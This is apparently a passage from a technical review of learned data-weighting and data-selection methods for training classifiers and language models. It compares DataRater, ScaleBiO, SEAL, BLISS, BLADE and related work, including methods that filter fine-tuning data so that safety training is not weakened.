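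The store of training examples that Zhang and Pfister use as a clean set has a similar limit. To first order, the fall in loss used to select each example is α times the dot product of its gradient with its training batch's average gradient. The score therefore measures agreement with the other training examples, so it would not catch a systematic error that affects most of a class. They average each score over many steps, which makes the selection steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

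If the training data is imbalanced but correctly labelled, a class-balanced sample of it can serve as the clean set, so no labels need checking. In this setting, Zhang and Pfister's method reached 67.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 200 to 1 imbalance, slightly below Meta-Weight-Net's 68.91%.

### Reusing the clean set for tuning and reporting

A team that has paid for clean labels will want to use them to choose step sizes, decide when to stop training and report a final accuracy, as well as to learn the weights. Stopping at the right time matters especially for Meta-Weight-Net, which overfits in long runs.

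The score on the clean set is a poor guide to all three, because the weights were learned from those images. Per-example weights are the most affected, since 1,000 clean images can't determine 50,000 separate weights. A weighting network with 301 parameters is much less able to fit the quirks of particular images.

Small clean sets also give imprecise accuracy estimates. An accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 1.1 points when measured on 1,000 images and about 3.4 points on 100. If someone tries 20 equally good settings and keeps the one that scores best on 1,000 images, its score will be about two points too high on average, assuming the errors in the scores are independent. Scores from similar classifiers tend to be correlated, so the real bias is probably smaller, but many published methods differ by two points or less.

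Ren and colleagues avoided some of this by setting aside another 5,000 images, with the same label noise as the training set, to monitor training and tune the competing methods. Noisy images can still serve these purposes because accuracy behaves like the mean absolute error under random label noise. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, a classifier with a true accuracy of A scores about 0.04 + 0.56A on the noisy labels, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the noise. Better classifiers still score higher, although the gaps between them shrink to 5/9 of their size. For a classifier with 87% accuracy, 5,000 noisy labels estimate accuracy about as precisely as 700 clean ones.

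A clean set chosen for its difficulty can't serve as a test set either, because the classifier's accuracy on it will be far lower than on typical data. Measuring final accuracy requires images drawn at random from the data the classifier will be used on.

Keeping the sets apart lowered accuracy by about 2% for Hoang and colleagues, because reserving a separate pool of images for the clean set left fewer images for training and fewer to choose the clean set from. But their pool came from the noisy training data, and checked images are usually scarcer. If Ren and colleagues' test of clean-set size is a fair guide, a project with 1,000 checked images could use 100 or 200 of them to learn the weights and keep the rest for tuning and the final evaluation.

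## Can learned weighting choose training data for language models?

Language models train on far more data than the image classifiers in the earlier tests. A model with a billion parameters may train on 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 12 million passages, and it usually uses each passage only once. A separate weight for each passage could not be refined over repeated visits, so either a weighting network has to score each passage or all the passages from one source have to share a weight.

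At the scale of language models, developers mostly use weights to filter training data. They score the candidate examples, train on the best ones and skip the rest, which saves computation. In the image tests, the weights multiplied the loss, so an example with a tiny weight took as much computation as any other. Filtering also gives rejected examples a weight of exactly zero, so the model can't slowly memorise them as it can examples with small positive weights.

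### A network that rates text

In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a weighting network with 50 million parameters. The network reads a whole passage and outputs one score, and a softmax turns the scores in a batch into weights that sum to one. A language model with 400 million parameters then takes two training steps with those weights. The algorithm differentiates the model's loss on held-out text through both steps and uses the resulting gradient to update the weighting network.

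The researchers tried unrolling one, two, four and eight training steps, and two worked about as well as more. Differentiating through even two steps involves the Hessian, so they needed special software to keep memory use manageable, and they ran the method on 64 Google TPU chips. To reduce noise in the hypergradient, they trained eight language models in parallel and averaged the rater updates from all of them. They also restarted the models periodically so that the rater learned from models at every stage of training.

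The "clean" set in these experiments was held-out text from the same dataset as the training text, so it was no cleaner. The density ratio is therefore 1 everywhere and the ideal weights are all equal. Filtering can still help because training stops long before the model has learned everything in the data, and some passages lower the held-out loss faster than others.

The trained rater works as a filter. To fill a batch of 256 passages while discarding 75% of candidates, the program draws 1,024 and keeps the 256 with the highest scores. The program can also judge passages one at a time, which suits large clusters. The probability of keeping a passage is then the probability that fewer than K of the B − 1 others in an imaginary batch of B would score higher. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the binomial coefficients, so for a passage of median quality with K = 2 and B = 4, it gives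 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Calian and colleagues trained one rater for each of three datasets and chose the share of data to discard by testing five values on a small model. The best share was 75% for the Pile, which is barely filtered, 50% for a lightly filtered version of the web dataset C4, and 10% for the standard version of C4. These shares were also best for larger models, up to a billion parameters. Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across the datasets, model sizes and tests. For the billion-parameter model on the Pile, filtering raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, from 41.5% to 46.2%.

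In the best case, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one's final score with 46.6% less computation, including the computation used to score passages. That figure excludes training the rater, which took 58.4% as much computation as training the billion-parameter model once. A team would therefore have to train at least two such models, or one larger model with similar savings, to save computation overall. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had a billion parameters. For fine-tuning, Calian and colleagues also computed hypergradients through models with 27 billion parameters, but only with compressed, low-rank updates instead of full ones, and they had to tune the setup carefully to fit the computation into memory.

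The low-rated passages in the Pile were mostly text a person would reject, such as garbled encodings, scanning errors, long tables of numbers and private encryption keys. The rater also gave low scores to text in other languages, because both the Pile and its held-out part are over 97% English. A clean set containing only cars causes the same problem. A team that wanted a multilingual model would have to include other languages in the held-out text.

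### Hand-written rules did more

The two versions of C4 allow a comparison with a much simpler method, filtering by hand-written rules. The standard version has been filtered with stricter rules, which include removing lines that don't end in punctuation and deleting repeated text. The table shows results for billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens. Lower loss is better, and the other columns show accuracy in per cent.

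| Training text | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly filtered C4 | 3.01 | 34.97 | 64.96 | 38.25 |
| Lightly filtered C4, then the rater | 2.99 | 36.90 | 66.65 | 35.96 |
| Standard C4 | 2.95 | 50.32 | 72.47 | 42.11 |
| Standard C4, then the rater | 2.97 | 50.81 | 72.63 | 43.16 |

The rules raised HellaSwag accuracy by 15 points, and the rater raised it by 2. The comparison is slightly unfair to the rater, whose objective was to predict messy web text, not to do well on these tests. The rules also clean up passages by deleting lines, which a filter can't do. But a team starting with raw web text should clearly apply simple rules first, and the rater then adds little.

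### Comparing two copies of the model

Other researchers avoid differentiating through training. They train two copies of the model and compare their losses, which turns the bilevel problem into one that needs only ordinary gradients.

Write L(θ, w) = Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(θ) for the weighted training loss. The inner problem requires θ to minimise L, which is the same as requiring

L(θ, w) − min_u L(u, w) = 0

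The left side is never negative, so it can serve as a penalty. Multiply it by a large number λ and add it to the clean-set loss G. The problem is then to choose the weights w and a set of parameters r that minimise

G(r) + λ [L(r, w) − min_u L(u, w)]

This involves a plain copy of the model, u, that trains only on the weighted data and a guided copy, r, that trains on the weighted data and the clean set together.

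The derivative with respect to w_i is

λ [ℓ_i(r) − ℓ_i(u)]

Changing w_i also moves the best u, but a small move doesn't change u's loss to first order because u is at a minimum. An example should therefore gain weight if its loss is lower under the guided copy than under the plain one, because learning from the clean set has made it easier to predict. Measuring this takes two forward passes and no second derivatives.

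For large λ, this difference equals the true hypergradient. The guided copy stays close to the plain one, at the point where the pull of the clean set balances the curvature H of the training loss:

r ≈ u − (1/λ) H⁻¹ ∇G(u)

Substituting this into the derivative gives

λ [ℓ_i(r) − ℓ_i(u)] ≈ −∇ℓ_i(u) · H⁻¹ ∇G(u)

This is the inverse-Hessian formula from earlier. Training the guided copy replaces the solver that had to find H⁻¹∇G.

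λ has to be large for the penalty method to be accurate. In the example with two data sources, the true hypergradient for w at w = 0.5 was −0.5. The plain copy settles at 0.5 and the guided copy at 0.5λ/(1 + λ). The penalty method's derivative is −0.5λ/(1 + λ), which is −0.25 for λ = 1, −0.455 for λ = 10 and −0.495 for λ = 100. The sign is right in every case, whereas one-step unrolling got it wrong when θ was far from the solution. However, these values assume that both copies are fully trained. A larger λ brings the copies closer together, and the method multiplies the difference between them by λ, so it also multiplies any error from incomplete training or random batches.

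### One weight per source

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, were the first to apply this method to models with about 30 billion parameters. They give each source of training data one weight, so they learn only 10 or 18 weights. At every step, they update the plain copy, the guided copy and the weights together. To save memory, they update only a random block of each copy's parameters.

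The average squared hypergradient provably shrinks like K^(−2/7) over K steps if the training loss is strongly convex. At that rate, making it ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as many steps, so we can learn little from the proof about real training runs.

In small tests with GPT-2, the training data contained equal numbers of English and Chinese instructions, while the clean set was 40% English and 60% Chinese. The learned weights came close to 40% for English and 60% for Chinese, as expected from the density ratio.

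For the main tests, they learned weights for 10 sources of maths, coding and general instructions. They then drew 20,000 of the 2.4 million examples in proportion to these weights and fine-tuned the model on them. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K. LESS selects examples whose gradients resemble the clean set's, and RHO-LOSS selects examples that the model predicts much worse than a reference model does.

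| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 53.6 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 78.1 |
| RHO-LOSS | 53.8 | 70.7 | 56.9 | out of memory |
| LESS | 52.5 | 71.6 | 57.9 | out of memory |
| ScaleBiO | 56.2 | 74.1 | 59.4 | 87.1 |

The method scores 2.6 to 9.1 points higher than equal weights and 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than the best competing method. With 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The evidence that learning the proportions helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that this method learns them best.

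The learned weights differed a lot between model families but much less within one. Pan and colleagues used the weights learned with Llama-3-8B to fine-tune Llama-3-70B, and its score on a ten-point conversation test rose from 7.85 to 8.05. Weights can therefore be learned on a small model and used for a larger one in the same family, but the best proportions for one family may not suit another.

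### Fine-tuning without losing safety training

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this training, even when the new data are harmless. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data therefore needs to find the examples that cause this. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a weighting problem in which the clean set is a collection of safe conversations. It learns a weight for each fine-tuning example, then fine-tunes the model on only the highest-ranked examples.

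The full method uses both copies of the model, but most of the experiments use a simpler version without the plain copy. This version assumes that the model could fit every fine-tuning example perfectly, so the plain copy's loss would be zero. The update then depends only on the guided copy's loss, much as in self-paced learning. Suppose a difficult but harmless example has a loss of 2 under both copies, and a harmful one has a loss of 0 under the plain copy and 2 under the guided copy. The full method lowers only the harmful example's weight, while the simpler version treats the two alike. Under the same assumption of a perfect fit, it also makes no difference which positive weights the examples have.

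In the main test, the fine-tuning data combined 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. The clean set contained more of the same ordinary instructions, so the method had to separate two visibly different sources. It kept 80% of the data, almost exactly the share that was safe. Each score below is a win rate, or how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. A score of 50 means the two did equally well.

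| Method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Ordinary instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 |
| All data plus 2–3% safety examples | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| SEAL plus safety examples | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 |

Adding a few safety examples is much easier than learning 112,000 weights, and it gave most of the benefit. On another model, Merlinite-7B, adding safety examples slightly beat SEAL on harmful requests (62.9 against 61.5). When all the fine-tuning data were harmless, the average win rate was only 0.7 points higher with SEAL than with random selection.

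Shen and colleagues learned the weights with Pythia-2.8B, and the data selected with those weights also worked for a larger model, Merlinite-7B. The next table shows the gains in win rate from fine-tuning Merlinite-7B on less data, compared with fine-tuning it on the full dataset. Fine-tuning on the full dataset took 16 hours.

| Data kept | Hours to learn weights | Hours to fine-tune | Safety gain | Gain on ordinary instructions |
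|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 0 | 13 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL, 80% | 14 | 13 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| Random 20% | 0 | 3 | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| SEAL, 20% | 14 | 3 | 14.5 | 4.7 |

A random fifth of the data preserved safety as well as the fifth that SEAL chose, and took 3 hours instead of 17. Training on less data probably keeps the model closer to its original, safer state, whichever examples are used. Shen and colleagues did gain almost two points on ordinary instructions by choosing the fifth with SEAL, but SEAL's safety advantage appeared only when the model trained on most of the data.

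### Why more training made the weighting network worse

SEAL learns a separate weight for each training example, so it can't score new ones. Replacing these weights with a weighting network should solve this, but Du, Li and Yang found that a network trained on ScaleBiO's objective gets worse as training continues.

One experiment mixed 2,575 maths problems from GSM8K with 1,125 unsafe conversations and used 100 harmful requests paired with refusals as the clean set. Accuracy was the share of the 1,125 lowest-weighted examples that were unsafe, so random guessing would score about 30%. The network's accuracy rose at first and then fell to around 60%, while most of its weights shrank towards zero.

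To see why, write Δ_i = ℓ_i(u) − ℓ_i(r) for the fall in example i's loss from the plain copy to the guided one. With weights that sum to S, a gradient step on ScaleBiO's objective changes each separate weight in proportion to

(Δ_i − Δ̄) / S

where Δ̄ is the weighted average of the differences. This is the update for normalised one-step weights, with Δ_i in place of the alignment, so the weights collapse in the same way. With differences of 3, −2 and 1, the useful third example ends up with the same weight as the harmful second one, and nothing is left to tell them apart. A network can't collapse completely, but it is under the same pressure.

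Du, Li and Yang replace the objective with ordinary regression. They first train the two copies of the model with equal weights, freeze them, and measure Δ_i for every training example. They then train the weighting network to predict these numbers by minimising

(1/N) Σ_i (s(x_i; φ) − Δ_i)²

where s(x_i; φ) is the network's output for example i. Each example now has its own target, which doesn't depend on how the others score. In the example above, the network would learn outputs near 3, −2 and 1, which keep the right order. On the mixture of maths problems and unsafe conversations, the regression network reached 98.58% accuracy on the examples it had trained on and 97.96% on new ones. Maths problems look very different from harmful conversations, however, so this is an easy test of whether it can recognise danger.

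The paper describes a network that ends in a sigmoid, which can't output negative numbers, but harmful examples have negative targets. An implementation could fix this by rescaling the targets or removing the sigmoid.

The regression method also leaves out part of the bilevel problem. Both copies train with equal weights, so the differences estimate the hypergradient only at that starting point. The weights never feed back into the model, and two identical examples get the same score even if one is redundant. Du, Li and Yang tried values of λ from 0.01 to 1, far below the large values the theory requires. At these values, the guided copy mostly fits the clean set, so the score is close to the loss change that *Train on Validation* measures.

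### Shortcuts

A weighting network can also learn a misleading shortcut. To test this, Du, Li and Yang added three artificial numbers to each example's input. In the training data, these numbers indicated whether the example was harmless or unsafe, but the researchers reversed them in the new data, so a network that relied on them would do badly there. The table shows accuracy in per cent when training was 80% complete.

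| Training method | Strong shortcut, seen data | Strong shortcut, new data | Weak shortcut, seen data | Weak shortcut, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleBiO, all models trained together | 76.00 | 32.44 | 75.56 | 55.56 |
| ScaleBiO's objective with frozen copies | 84.71 | 46.31 | 84.00 | 60.53 |
| Regression with frozen copies | 99.56 | 84.97 | 98.76 | 93.60 |

With the strong shortcut, ScaleBiO's network did little better than guessing on new data. Regression was much more robust, though it still lost 15 points.

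Du, Li and Yang explain the difference using a linear weighting network with one easy feature and one hard feature. The easy feature is the one more strongly correlated with Δ. Under ScaleBiO's objective, the push to use the easy feature never weakens, however much the network already uses it, whereas under regression it shrinks as the prediction error falls.

The proof explains less than it seems to, because if the two features are uncorrelated, both objectives give them coefficients in the same proportion at every step, and the two networks rank the examples identically. The argument is more plausible for larger networks, where the remaining error can lead the network to learn new features, but the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

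### Transfer to new data and larger models

The harder test used two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, which contain few obviously harmful examples. Du, Li and Yang used each method to select the 1,000 examples it ranked as most harmful. They then fine-tuned a safe model on those examples and measured how often the model answered harmful requests. A higher rate means the method was better at finding harmful data. The table averages the results over three models, both datasets and three sets of requests.

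| Method | Scoring the dataset it trained on (%) | Scoring the other dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.29 | – |
| Bi-Anchoring, a similarity heuristic | 42.61 | – |
| ScaleBiO, one weight per example | 37.38 | – |
| ScaleBiO's objective with a weighting network | 32.70 | 23.94 |
| SEAL's objective with a weighting network | 33.78 | 25.76 |
| Regression | 53.64 | 48.51 |

The networks trained on the older objectives did worse than random choice on a new dataset, while the regression network lost only about five points. It also beat the heuristic on average, but the heuristic was better at finding harmful data in Alpaca for Llama-3-8B. The regression network had some help from a hand-made input that flagged numbers and words such as "list" and "calculate". This input was included because earlier research had found that lists and maths can weaken safety training.

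Ranking the examples directly by Δ, without a network, did much worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 41.0%, against 59.2% with the network, and on Alpaca it was worse than random choice. The individual values of Δ are evidently noisy, and the network averages out some of the noise by giving similar examples similar scores.

A weighting network trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter model can also choose data for a 7-billion-parameter model. This took about a sixth of the time and kept 78% of the success rate on the original dataset and 84% on the other.

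For ordinary instruction tuning, Du, Li and Yang trained the network on 50,000 examples and used it to choose from a pool of 197,000. Training took 13.4 hours, compared with 59.8 for ScaleBiO and 39.6 for SEAL, which learned weights for the whole pool. Most of the time saved comes from the smaller training set. Per training example, their method is slightly faster than ScaleBiO and slower than SEAL. Scoring the rest of the pool also requires computing a gradient for every candidate, because the network's inputs include distances between gradients.

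The gains depended on the task. The table gives average scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on data chosen by each method.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | Programming problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.15 | 27.93 |
| LESS | 21.25 | 26.57 |
| RDS+, another similarity heuristic | 20.87 | 28.15 |
| SEAL, one weight per example | 16.35 | 25.00 |
| ScaleBiO, one weight per example | 17.13 | 26.35 |
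| Regression | 23.87 | 29.05 |

On maths, regression beat random choice by almost nine points and the best heuristic by 2.6. On programming, SEAL and ScaleBiO did worse than random choice, as did their versions with a weighting network. Regression was 1.1 points ahead, but that is fewer than two of the test's 148 problems.

### A small model in place of the large one

*BLISS* (Hao, Yu et al., 2026) reduces the computation by learning the weights on a much smaller model. To choose data for a model with a billion parameters, it uses a stand-in and a weighting network with about 160 million parameters each. The stand-in trains on the weighted text and also learns to imitate the large model's predictions, so that the two benefit from similar data. It takes one or five training steps between updates of the weighting network, depending on the size of the target model. Three steps of gradient descent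 approximate the inverse-Hessian product. The weighting network then scores the corpus, and the large model trains on the top 20%. *BLISS* repeats the selection as the large model improves, restarting the stand-in each time.

All the models trained on 25 billion tokens. Averaged over nine tests, the billion-parameter model scored 46.4% with randomly chosen text, 47.5% with MATES, which predicts the effect of a single training step on each example, and 47.9% with BLISS. The paper gives each average a standard error of about 1.4 points, but this seems to be the mean of the nine tests' errors. If the tests are independent, the average's standard error is about 0.5 points. The gain over randomly chosen text is therefore probably real, but the lead over MATES could be chance.

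BLISS also used more computation than random selection, 11% more for this model and 27% more for one with 410 million parameters. Over 80% of the extra computation went into scoring the corpus rather than learning the weights, because keeping 20% means reading five passages for every one used. With equal total computation, the random baseline could train on more text. The selected data can be reused, though. Hao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on text chosen for the smaller one, and after three rounds it scored 49.0%, compared with 47.6% with MATES.

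### Choosing single tokens

*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty method to individual tokens. Within each batch, it computes each token's loss under the model being trained and under a guided copy, then trains on the 60% of tokens with the largest differences. The other tokens stay in the input as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

Every 1,000 steps, the method makes a new guided copy by briefly training a copy of the current model on the clean set and the selected text. An earlier method, RHO-1, trains a fixed reference model in advance. As the main model catches up with that reference, the differences shrink towards zero or below and stop being informative. Renewing the guided copy prevents this. The weights also can't collapse, because the method selects tokens afresh for each batch and always keeps the same share.

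They continued training existing models on web pages about maths, using maths questions with worked answers as the clean set. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests and training time for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

| Training data | Tokens trained on | Average accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 13.4 | 0 |
| Everything | 5 billion | 16.7 | 315 |
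| Random 60% | 3 billion | 14.7 | 189 |
| RHO-1 | 3 billion | 25.7 | 432 |
| BLADE | 3 billion | 29.7 | 494 |

BLADE took 2.6 times as long as training on random tokens, but it raised maths accuracy by 15 points, far more than training on all the text did. It beat training on random tokens by 11.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 11.6 with a 13-billion-parameter model. With a broader mixture of text and general tests, the lead fell to 2.3 points. The simpler RHO-1 also achieved most of the gain on maths.

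For their maths result, Wang and colleagues don't report a baseline model trained directly on the clean questions. Those questions are much more like the tests than web pages are, and a team that had them would naturally train on them. The instruction-tuning test by Du, Li and Yang lacks the same baseline.

### What each system gains and costs

The table compares the systems with random selection or unfiltered data at the same number of training examples or tokens.

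| System | What gets a weight | How it looks ahead | Extra computation | Example of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRater | Each passage, through a network | Differentiates through 2 steps | 58% of a billion-parameter training run, plus scoring | HellaSwag 41.5% to 46.2% (the Pile) |
| ScaleBiO | Each source | Compares two copies | Training a second copy | GSM8K 65.0% to 74.1% (Qwen-2-7B) |
| SEAL | Each example | Usually one guided copy | 14 hours before 13 hours of fine-tuning | Safety gain of 15.7 points, against 5.0 for random choice |
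| Regression on loss differences | Each example, through a network | Compares two frozen copies | 13.4 hours, plus scoring | GSM8K 15.2% to 23.9% (Llama-2-7B) |
| BLISS | Each passage, through a network | 1 or 5 steps of a small stand-in, with an approximate inverse Hessian | 11% to 27% of the training run | Average of nine tests 46.4% to 47.9% |
| BLADE | Each token | Renews the guided copy every 1,000 steps | 2.6 times as long as random tokens | Maths average 14.7% to 29.7% |

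The large gains came from targeted experiments, in which the clean set resembled the final test and most of the candidate data did not. In general pretraining, where the candidates and the tests are both broad, selection added one or two points to the average scores. DataRater and BLISS can spread the computation for learning the weights over several models, while BLADE repeats its selection in every training run.
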